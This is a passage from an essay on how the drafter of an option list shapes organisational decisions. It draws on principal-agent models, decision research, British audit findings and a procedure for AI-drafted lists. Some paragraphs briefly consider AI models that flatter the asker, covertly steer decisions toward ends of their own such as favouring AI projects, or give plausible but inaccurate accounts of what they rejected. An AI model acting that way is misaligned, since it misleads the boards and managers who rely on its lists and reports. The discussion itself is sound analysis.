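The London airport case shows a limit to the drafter's power. The government overturned the Roskill commission's recommendation. Alexander attributes this mainly to well-organized political opposition and partly to the fact that the commission was not unanimous. In terms of the earlier example, ministers had a decent status quo and an option outside the recommendation, the dissenting commissioner's site.

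### When the proposer knows what it left out

Economists have modeled the acquisitions department's situation. They usually assume that an agent knows which projects are available and proposes one to a principal, who can check the proposal but cannot see what the agent left out. These models show what a decision-maker could do about managers hiding good projects, but not how often managers do so.

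The usual approval rule can encourage managers to hide better options. Many companies approve a project if its net present value is positive, meaning that its future cash flows, valued in today's money, exceed its cost. Suppose a division manager could build a large plant for $100 million that adds $12 million in value, or a small one for $20 million that adds $15 million. A manager who wants a bigger division will propose only the large plant, and headquarters will approve it. If headquarters instead required at least 20 cents of added value per dollar invested, the large plant would not qualify, and the manager would have to reveal the small one.

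Berkovitch and Israel, in *Why the NPV Criterion Does not Maximize NPV*, argue on these grounds that measures such as value per dollar can lead to better choices, because they favor smaller projects and so restrain managers who want to build empires. In their model, these measures are useful because they disagree with net present value, which is why finance textbooks criticize them.

In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2008, later published in *Econometrica*), Armstrong and Vickers conclude more generally that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the principal should refuse some projects that would be worth accepting on their own. In the worked example, the board could announce that it will reject anything worth less than $7 million. The department would then list C, and the company would gain $2 million more than it did from D. But if D were the only option, the board would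 have to turn it down and keep a status quo worth $1 million less than D.

The best rule is stricter for proposals that benefit the agent more. Armstrong and Vickers also find that, under fairly general conditions, it should be stricter when the agent has more projects to choose from. But if the agent must work to find projects, the principal may need to accept some bad ones, because an agent who expects frequent refusals will stop looking. That reason for leniency doesn't apply to a language model that writes twenty options in a minute. Both results suggest that a board can be stricter with options that took little effort to produce and came from a large pool.

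*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) shows that a company can set a simple minimum standard for a drafter's proposals and expect at least half of what it would get by searching equally hard itself, however different the drafter's interests are. The proof builds on a problem in which a gambler sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each immediately. With a well-chosen minimum, the gambler can expect at least half as much as someone who sees all the prizes in advance. This holds even if the least valuable acceptable prize comes first, which is equivalent to a drafter proposing the least valuable option that meets the standard.

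The loss is at most half, and often much less. Suppose a drafter has found five options, each equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to $10 million to the company, and the status quo is worth nothing. A company that saw all five would expect the best one to be worth $8.3 million.

| Drafter's preferences | Company accepts anything | Company refuses anything below $6 million |
|---|---|---|
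| Unrelated to the company's | $5.0 million | $7.4 million |
| Directly opposed to the company's | $1.7 million | $6.8 million |

In this example, a minimum standard takes away most of a drafter's power, even if the drafter is hostile. But to set the right standard, the company has to know how many options the drafter looked at and roughly how valuable such options tend to be. It must also enforce the standard by rejecting an option worth $5 million when it has no other, which is difficult for a board that has already waited six months for a proposal.

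In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2023) examine what a principal gains by letting the agent propose several projects. They assume the principal doesn't know which projects are likely to exist, and they look for the rule that minimizes the principal's worst-case loss compared with knowing every project. In their hardest case, one project is worth 1 to the agent and ½ to the principal. There may also be a second project, worth nothing to the agent and 1 to the principal.

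If the principal always accepts the first project, the agent will hide the second, and the principal loses ½. If the principal always refuses the first, the principal again loses ½ when it is the only project. Allowing two proposals does not by itself reduce this loss, because an agent whose favorite would be accepted on its own has no reason to mention the other.

A lottery reduces the principal's worst-case loss to ¼. The principal promises to accept the first project half the time when the agent proposes it alone, and to choose between the two by coin toss when the agent proposes both. The agent expects a payoff of ½ either way, so it loses nothing by revealing the second project. Guo and Shmaya prove that two proposals are enough to achieve the lowest worst-case loss in their model. The principal must be free to reject everything, since otherwise the agent would propose only its favorite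 and always get it.

This is why the second option in the worked example was useless. The acquisitions department had nothing to gain from listing a good one. Few boards would decide a merger by coin toss, but some do something similar when they occasionally let a department have its preferred project, provided it has been open about the others. In Guo and Shmaya's model, principals who receive several proposals sometimes pass over their own favorite.

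Competition between drafters is a more familiar remedy. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) models agents who each benefit only if the principal picks their proposal. If the agents know one another's options, the agent with the best option for the principal has to propose something worth at least as much to the principal as the runner-up's best option. If the manufacturer's engineering department had a best idea worth $6 million, the acquisitions department would have to list C or better to win. If the engineers' best idea were worth only $2 million, their presence would make no difference.

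Hajiaghayi and colleagues therefore find little benefit from adding agents whose skills are very unequal. Competition can also fail if agents know only roughly what options the others have. It can work well when the agents are similar and their interests are unrelated, but without those conditions the agents can each propose whichever of their options is worst for the principal.

### Executives already delegate the drafting

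Executives delegated much of this work long before AI could do it. In more than 40 percent of the decisions in Nutt's 1986 article, a staff or outside expert managed the development of the solution. The executive gave the expert broad responsibility and withheld approval until the expert had demonstrated the solution's value. Nutt observes that this pushed experts to build a case and sell it, which sometimes left less attention for winning over the people who would use the result.

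Guo and Shmaya cite a 1984 survey of 121 multinational firms in which 88 percent of respondents said that investment projects started lower in the organization, while 70 percent said that decision-making was centralized. In most of these firms, junior people probably determined which projects senior people could choose from. The survey is more than forty years old and does not show whether the proposals were biased.

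Executives can also draft the list. Some executives in Nutt's cases had a pet idea and waited for a problem that would justify it. Others chose which organizations to visit, or which literature to review, to make their idea look desirable. An executive who does this before going to the board has the same power over the directors as the acquisitions department has in the example.

An executive who asks a language model for options instead of a planning department therefore takes some power away from the planners. Some of it goes to whoever writes the prompt, since that person decides what problem the model will address, and some to whoever decides which of the model's options go further. The model's developer also has some influence through training, usually without knowing that the company exists. A finance director who passes only one of the model's options to the board is still drafting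 the board's list.

AI can even strengthen a human drafter who has a stake in the outcome. The acquisitions department once had to spend weeks making E look like a serious alternative to D, but a model can write a plausible case for E and three more losing options in an afternoon. That would make it easier to mislead a board that takes a long paper as evidence that the department searched hard.

### Whether AI gives drafters more power

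The best argument that AI will concentrate this power is that one system can draft for many people. Suppose that 20 divisions each have a different drafter, and each drafter independently has a 10 percent chance of missing the division's best option. On average two divisions miss it, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in 100,000. If one system drafts for all 20 and any mistake it makes is repeated in every division, the average is still two, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 20 miss their best option. An advisory board could notice two bad decisions by comparing divisions, but the comparison would not reveal a mistake that all 20 had made.

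The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), an opinion piece by the strategist Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, extends this worry to whole industries. Dobra-Kiel argues that if many firms use the same models, they may develop the same blind spots even when their data differ, so their errors would coincide. The piece offers a hypothetical example rather than evidence from companies, but the concern is reasonable because separate sessions with the same model produce similar answers.

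A drafter is also harder to guard against when nobody knows its aims. The board knows that the acquisitions department likes acquisitions, so it can be more suspicious when the department proposes a purchase than when it proposes a repair program. Armstrong and Vickers's best rule is stricter on proposals that benefit the agent more, so a board can't apply it to a model if it doesn't know what the model tends to favor.

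Still, not knowing the agent's aims may matter less than it seems. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's minimum standard is based only on a proposal's value to the principal. They suggest that knowing how much the agent searched matters more than knowing how good the proposal is for the agent. A company can ask a model to keep every option it generated and can run the same request a hundred times to see what else comes up, neither of which it could do with a finance director.

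The loss of drafting skills might matter more in the long run. In the worked example, a director who could suggest B protected the company from the department's list. If managers stop drafting options because a model does it faster, fewer of them will be able to suggest a missing option ten years later. Executives who trust AI above their own judgment may not suggest one even if they can. Dobra-Kiel points out that a person can rigorously test three possibilities without asking whether they were the right three. Companies also lost drafting skills when they relied on the same consultants for years, but they could usually hire other consultants.

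However, a language model makes it much easier to ask for another list. A board that wanted a fourth option from the acquisitions department might once have waited two months for it. A director can now ask a model for ten more during the meeting. The drafter's power depended partly on how hard it was to get more options. Dobra-Kiel argues that AI can produce a coherent account of a problem with almost no effort, while checking it takes as much work as before, so people have less reason to look for another. That seems right about checking, but the objection is weaker when a rough comparison is enough to show that a better option is missing, as it would be with A and D.

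AI also lets more people draft proposals. A works council, a small shareholder or a newly appointed director rarely had the staff to prepare a serious counterproposal. Any of them can now produce a first version in an hour with a model and the company's published accounts. Hajiaghayi and colleagues' results suggest that competition works best between drafters of similar ability, and AI may bring weaker drafters closer to stronger ones. The benefit will be smaller if everyone uses the same model.

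Finally, a drafter can lose its position if people discover what it left out. The acquisitions department gains 7 by getting the board to accept D instead of A. If it would lose influence worth 20 when discovered, it gains from hiding A only while the chance of discovery is below 35 percent. That chance is normally low, because the company never finds out what A would have earned. But a company can test a model by giving it the facts of old decisions, without the outcomes, and checking whether it lists the options that experienced managers now think were best. If the model does badly, the company may replace it the same day, which it can seldom do with a department.

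An AI model probably weakens individual drafters in companies where several people still prepare options and anyone may question a list. The same model is likely to strengthen the drafter in a company that relies on it alone to prepare options, dismisses the staff who used to do so, and sends the list straight to the board.

### A drafter with aims and a drafter with blind spots

In the example so far, the acquisitions department has known about A and hidden it. A drafter that had never thought of A could produce the same board paper. Debnam's distinction between covert control and general bias matters here because the two drafters call for different responses.

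Suppose the board again refuses anything worth less than $7 million. A department that is hiding better options will list C, and the company gets $7 million. A department that knows only D has nothing acceptable to offer, so the company keeps the status quo, worth $4 million, instead of getting $5 million from D. The strict rule is therefore worth using only if the board thinks the chance that the department is hiding better options is more than one in three.

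Asking for more options, by contrast, worked with the Oklahoma students because they had overlooked parking ideas and had no reason to conceal them. A manager with a favorite project will answer the same request with option E. An option from an independent source helps in both situations, and in the worked example it is worth an average of $7.5 million either way. But it is hard to find a source that draws from the options the drafter left out.

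A pattern of omissions can help to distinguish a self-interested drafter from a merely narrow one. If the options missing from twenty lists would all have reduced the acquisitions department's budget, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a merely narrow drafter should also miss options that would have suited it.

The tests of language models described earlier mostly suggest that models offer a narrow range of options, although a sycophantic model also favors the aims of whoever is asking. Few of those tests were designed to detect a model steering a decision toward an end of its own, so they are weak evidence that no model would. The closest they come to showing such steering is an apparent preference for AI projects. That preference could come from the training text, but a board that received an AI project at the top of every list would lose just as much as if the model were promoting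 AI projects for an end of its own.

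## What gets more alternatives considered, and at what cost?

In experiments, people think of more and better alternatives when they work from written objectives, and groups make better decisions when some members argue against the first proposal. Rules that require several options are easier to enforce, but when auditors examined British government decisions made under such rules, most had only one fully costed option. All these methods take time, and some leave people less willing to accept the decision.

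### Starting from objectives

To generate options from objectives, executives list what they want to achieve and ask how to achieve each one. They then look for options that serve several objectives at once. At the machine-tool manufacturer, executives asking how to win back customers might think of cutting prices or buying the rival. Asking how to reduce breakdowns would lead them to a different option, redesigning a part.

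*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of decisions that mattered personally to the participants. In the first, people identified less than half of their alternatives, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they listed. In the other four, using objectives as prompts increased the number and quality of alternatives. The first result differs from the handball experiment, where players' earliest ideas tended to be their best. If overlooked alternatives are as good as listed ones, searching for more is worth about as much as the best-of-n calculation suggests.

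*Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* reports that prompting people with objectives could also substitute for experience in some decisions, and that it worked immediately. Part of the improvement came from people considering more objectives while they thought of alternatives.

Executives forget many of their own objectives, so they may need help listing them before they look for alternatives. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) compared several kinds of help. People listed more objectives, of the same quality, when they were given category names to think about. For the manufacturer, these might be customers, employees, suppliers and finances. The same happened when the researchers challenged people to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing.

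These experiments mostly concern personal decisions, in which people don't have to agree on objectives with anyone else. In organizations, the objectives can be the weakest part of the decision. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2020* (2020), which examined how British officials assess spending proposals, found that many proposals had a weak strategic case, the part that should include well-defined objectives. It concluded that this fundamentally undermined the next step, drawing up a long list of options. The current guidance, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), advises officials to describe the outcome they want instead of the thing they plan to build. For example, officials who write "better transport between two cities" instead of "a new road between two cities" can still consider a railway.

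### Ruling out the obvious option

In *Decisive*, Chip and Dan Heath suggest asking what people would do if none of the options they are considering were available. MIT Sloan Management Review refers executives to this "vanishing options test". The manufacturer's board could ask what the firm would do about its lost customers if the rival were no longer for sale. The question takes a few minutes, and directors can answer it without relying on whoever drafted the list.

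The Oklahoma parking experiments, in which hints helped students who thought they had run out of ideas, may be the most relevant evidence. The hint to find more parking without building any works much like the Heaths' question, since it rules out the multistory structure most students had proposed. But the evidence is indirect, because the experimenters also gave students hints about where to look.

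The Heaths also recommend asking what a successor would do. According to McKinsey Quarterly, this question helped Andy Grove of Intel decide in the mid-1980s to move resources from memory chips to microprocessors. But Intel already knew about both businesses, so the example shows only that the question can help someone choose between known options, not find a new one.

In the same interview, Olivier Sibony of the consulting firm McKinsey recommends asking everyone who proposes an investment for their second-best choice too. He says the second choice is rarely better than the first, but one division's two proposals may both be better than anything from another division. Suppose two divisions each have two projects, worth $10 million on average with a standard deviation of $5 million, and the company can afford two of the four. If each division submits only its best project, the company can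 expect $25.6 million. If the company picks the best two from all four, it can expect $26.6 million. This gain depends on each division submitting its real second choice.

### Writing lists before the meeting

In the nominal group technique, group members silently write down their ideas, read them out in turn, discuss them and then vote. Saylor Academy's *Decision-Making in Groups* recommends the technique for meetings that have to solve a problem or produce ideas, but not for every meeting. It also advises leaders not to state their preferences at the start.

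The main evidence for writing separately comes from research on brainstorming. In 1958, Donald Taylor and colleagues at Yale compared groups of four who brainstormed together with sets of four people who worked alone. After the separate lists were combined and duplicates removed, the people working alone had produced nearly twice as many ideas. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe later attributed much of the difference to taking turns, because people cannot say their ideas while someone else is talking. These experiments counted ideas and did not test whether organizations made better decisions.

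Separate lists also reveal disagreement that a meeting might hide. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favored the same alternative, and in others they disagreed. Some groups also had a devil's advocate, who argued against the preferred alternative. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favorite. If the manufacturer's executives write down their preferences before the chief executive speaks, the company can find out whether they really disagree.

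### Building a rival plan

In 1969, Richard Mason proposed a more demanding form of opposition, now called dialectical inquiry. One half of a team writes a recommendation and lists the assumptions behind it. The other half works out contrary assumptions and builds a competing plan on them. The two halves then debate which assumptions are right and write a final recommendation together. At the manufacturer, the first half might recommend buying the rival because it assumes customers want a larger supplier. The second half might assume that customers are tired of breakdowns and propose a repair program.

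Cosier points out that dialectical inquiry requires a second plan, while a devil's advocate only has to criticize the first. Comparing the two methods should therefore show whether the second plan adds anything beyond the criticism.

In a 1986 laboratory experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry with groups that sought consensus. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together.

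*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with middle managers who were advancing quickly in their careers. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus but lower acceptance of them, and this time the two methods did not differ. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either method made better recommendations than their average member had made alone, while consensus groups did not.

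Criticizing a plan may even produce more alternatives than proposing a rival one. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry. A group with two complete plans may concentrate on choosing between them, while a group whose only plan has been criticized has to look for another. Groups that communicated by computer also considered more solutions than those that met in person, but needed more rounds of voting to agree.

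Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favor devil's advocacy (criticizing a proposal), while case studies in organizations support dialectical inquiry (also building a complete rival plan). The experiments used mostly students and had no real leader to run the process or enforce its result. The case studies used working managers, but a company that tries one method on a decision cannot know what it would have decided with another. Criticizing the first proposal therefore has good support, but the evidence that a team must also build a rival plan is weaker.

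Opposition can make a decision harder to carry out. In the experiment reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams could find the best solution only by pooling what each member knew. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict, which could hinder implementation. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) also report that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict intensifies. Paul Nutt measured success by whether organizations kept using a decision, so a method that improved decisions but annoyed the people carrying them out might look useless by that measure.

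The process can also be slow. The two-group procedure in Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) produces a revised proposal only at the third meeting, and more meetings follow until both groups agree. But the middle managers in the 1989 experiment became faster and made better decisions as they gained experience with each method.

### Requiring a minimum number

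Under the current Green Book, British officials should shortlist around five options, so that decision-makers have "genuine choices rather than a single pre-determined outcome". The five are normally business as usual, the minimum that meets the objectives, the option that looks best so far, a more ambitious version of that option, and a less ambitious one.

Three of the five are versions of one idea, and the minimum can easily be a fourth. The manufacturer could fill such a list with buying the rival, buying the rival and its main supplier, buying only the rival's service business, buying a minority stake, and carrying on as before. All but the last are acquisitions, though a director might count five options. Comparing the acquisitions shows whether extra spending is worthwhile, but not whether the company should buy anything.

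The different ideas are supposed to come earlier, in the long list. Officials are advised to choose separately what the project will cover, what kind of solution to use, who will deliver it, how quickly, and who will pay. They drop the unworkable choices and combine the rest. In the Treasury's example, a program to link five cities by road, the remaining choices allow 36 combinations besides business as usual. All 36 are roads, which is reasonable if a higher-level plan has already compared roads with railways, but readers can't tell from the number of combinations whether anyone made that comparison.

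The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study alternatives to major projects that would significantly affect the environment. It sets no minimum number, but since 2023 it has required agencies to consider a reasonable range of feasible alternatives that meet the project's purpose, and to analyze taking no action. An agency can shorten the list by defining the purpose narrowly. In the 1990s, the Army Corps of Engineers assessed a proposed dam in Illinois that would supply water to a city and a neighboring water district. The Corps defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, which excluded supplying them separately. A federal appeals court rejected that definition in 1997. This case doesn't show how often agencies avoid considering alternatives in this way.

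### What auditors found

The best evidence on whether such rules work comes from *Option Appraisal* (2011) by the National Audit Office, which audits the British government for Parliament. The office examined 45 final impact assessments, which set out the likely effects of a proposed policy. Only 12 included money values for both the costs and benefits of an alternative to the preferred option.

Officials said the final documents focused on the preferred option and left out earlier work, so the auditors examined 24 assessments from before and during public consultation. They write that 12 of these had fully costed more than one option, but the categories in their table add up to nine. Even 12 would be only half, at a stage when the analysis could still have changed the policy.

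The rules at the time also required a "do nothing" or "do minimum" option on the final shortlist, but only five of the 45 assessments put a money value on its costs or benefits. This count may overstate how often officials neglected the option, because they often measure other options by how much they differ from doing nothing, which then has a value of zero by definition. The Treasury now advises against measuring options this way, partly because carrying on as before also has costs and benefits.

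Padding was harder to find. Of eight business cases for large spending projects, two had only one costed option. Another two had minor flaws, because officials had either dropped promising options too early or included options that clearly could not meet the objectives. So at most two of the eight contained obvious padding, while other business cases compared four workable options in detail. But auditors can recognize an impossible option more easily than a feasible one included because it would lose, so the audit is better evidence that officials left alternatives undeveloped than that they rarely padded their lists.

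Some of the lists were short because ministers had already decided. Departments' chief economists told the auditors that this was common, though one said there was usually still a choice about how to carry out the decision. Economists also often joined too late. Only 28 of the 70 who answered a question about impact assessments agreed that they were involved enough to influence the options.

Auditors and departments can also disagree about what a missing option was worth. The audit office thought the government could have got better value if it had seriously considered opening the hard shoulder of the M25, London's orbital motorway, to traffic instead of widening the road. The transport department replied that using the hard shoulder would have brought smaller benefits, and that ministers had deliberately paid more for larger ones.

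The Treasury's 2020 review describes similar problems nine years later. Officials sometimes fitted the analysis to a project already chosen, and local governments sometimes hired consultants who may have been told to produce a high ratio of benefits to costs. The 2026 Green Book warns that officials are still tempted to skip generating options. The rule clearly did not guarantee a real comparison, but it may still have helped, since none of these documents compares similar decisions made with and without a minimum.

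### A procedure for AI-drafted lists

Suppose five executives at the manufacturer want a language model to help them find ways to win back customers. The chief executive already favors buying the rival. The executives could proceed as follows.

Before anyone opens the model, each executive spends 20 minutes writing objectives under the categories of customers, employees, suppliers and finances. An assistant removes the names and combines the lists. Each executive then spends another 20 minutes writing options for the combined objectives. Four list the purchase, two list a price cut, and only the service manager lists making the machines more reliable.

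The assistant gives the model the objectives, the customer complaints and the limit on borrowing, but not the executives' options or the chief executive's theory about why customers are leaving, so a sycophantic model would have less to agree with. The assistant asks for ten options that differ in kind, at least half of which involve no acquisition, and repeats the request with another company's model in case the first has a narrow range. People then group suggestions that are variants of the same option. Twenty suggestions might turn out to be eight distinct options, three of which the executives had already thought of.

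Next, the assistant asks each model what it rejected and why. The model may not have rejected anything, and its answer may be a plausible explanation produced only in response to the question. The answer can still contain useful options, but the company should not treat it as a record of what the model did. The company can get a more reliable record by saving the full lists and having a person write down why they dropped each option. The UK government's *Business Case Reviewers Checklist* similarly has reviewers check whether officials recorded each option's pros and cons and why they rejected it or carried it forward.

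Finally, the board paper records where each option came from and how thoroughly people studied it. It might show that the purchase came from the chief executive, improving reliability from the service manager, and renting out machines with a guarantee against breakdowns from an AI model. It would also show that the finance department costed these three and the executives dropped the rest after a rough comparison. After keeping such records for 20 decisions, the company can check whether any chosen options came from outside the chief executive's office and what kinds of options people keep dropping.

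| Step | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Write objectives first | Experiments by Siebert and Keeney and Bond and colleagues | It works as well for company decisions as for personal ones |
| List options before reading the draft | Brainstorming experiments, and a study of writers who consulted a model | It keeps executives from settling for the model's list |
| Ask for options that differ in kind | The parking hints, and tests of prompts for product ideas | The wider range leads to better strategic decisions |
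| Ask what was rejected and why | The National Audit Office found that officials dropped promising options too early | Asking brings good options back |
| Record where each option came from | No direct test | The records reveal a biased or narrow drafter |

Separate experiments provide some support for each of the first three steps, but little evidence of how well the steps work together.

### What more alternatives cost

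The procedure above would take the executives about 40 minutes each before any discussion, which is very little for an acquisition but too much for a routine purchase. Formal rules can take far more work to follow. Green Book users complained that the guidance was too long and complicated, and that public bodies lacked the staff and skills to follow it. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, the government's response includes a much shorter version and clearer advice on how much detail projects of different sizes need.

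More options also leave less time to analyze each one. Suppose the manufacturer's finance department has a fixed number of hours, and the variance of its errors grows in proportion to the number of options it studies. Its judgments have a reliability of 0.5 when it studies two. If options are independent and their values have a standard deviation of $5 million, as before, choosing between two yields an average of $2.0 million more than having a single option. That gain rises to $3.0 million with four options and peaks at $3.2 million with seven. Adding options is therefore worth the thinner analysis at first, but going beyond four or five adds very little. The calculation also overstates the value of long lists, because every feasibility study has some fixed costs and a hurried one may miss a problem that matters later.

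A long list of options can falsely reassure a board. "We considered 20 options" used to suggest weeks of work, but now a language model may have produced the list in a few minutes. Directors would learn more from how many options were distinct and how many of those had cost estimates. The British auditors used something like the second measure.

Sometimes one option is plainly good and looking for others only causes delay. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers find that a faulty bearing causes most of the breakdowns, and that replacing it would save $2.4 million a year. Every month spent comparing alternatives would cost $200,000. Replacing the bearing also rules nothing else out, so the executives could order the repair that day and keep comparing the larger, less reversible ways to win back customers.
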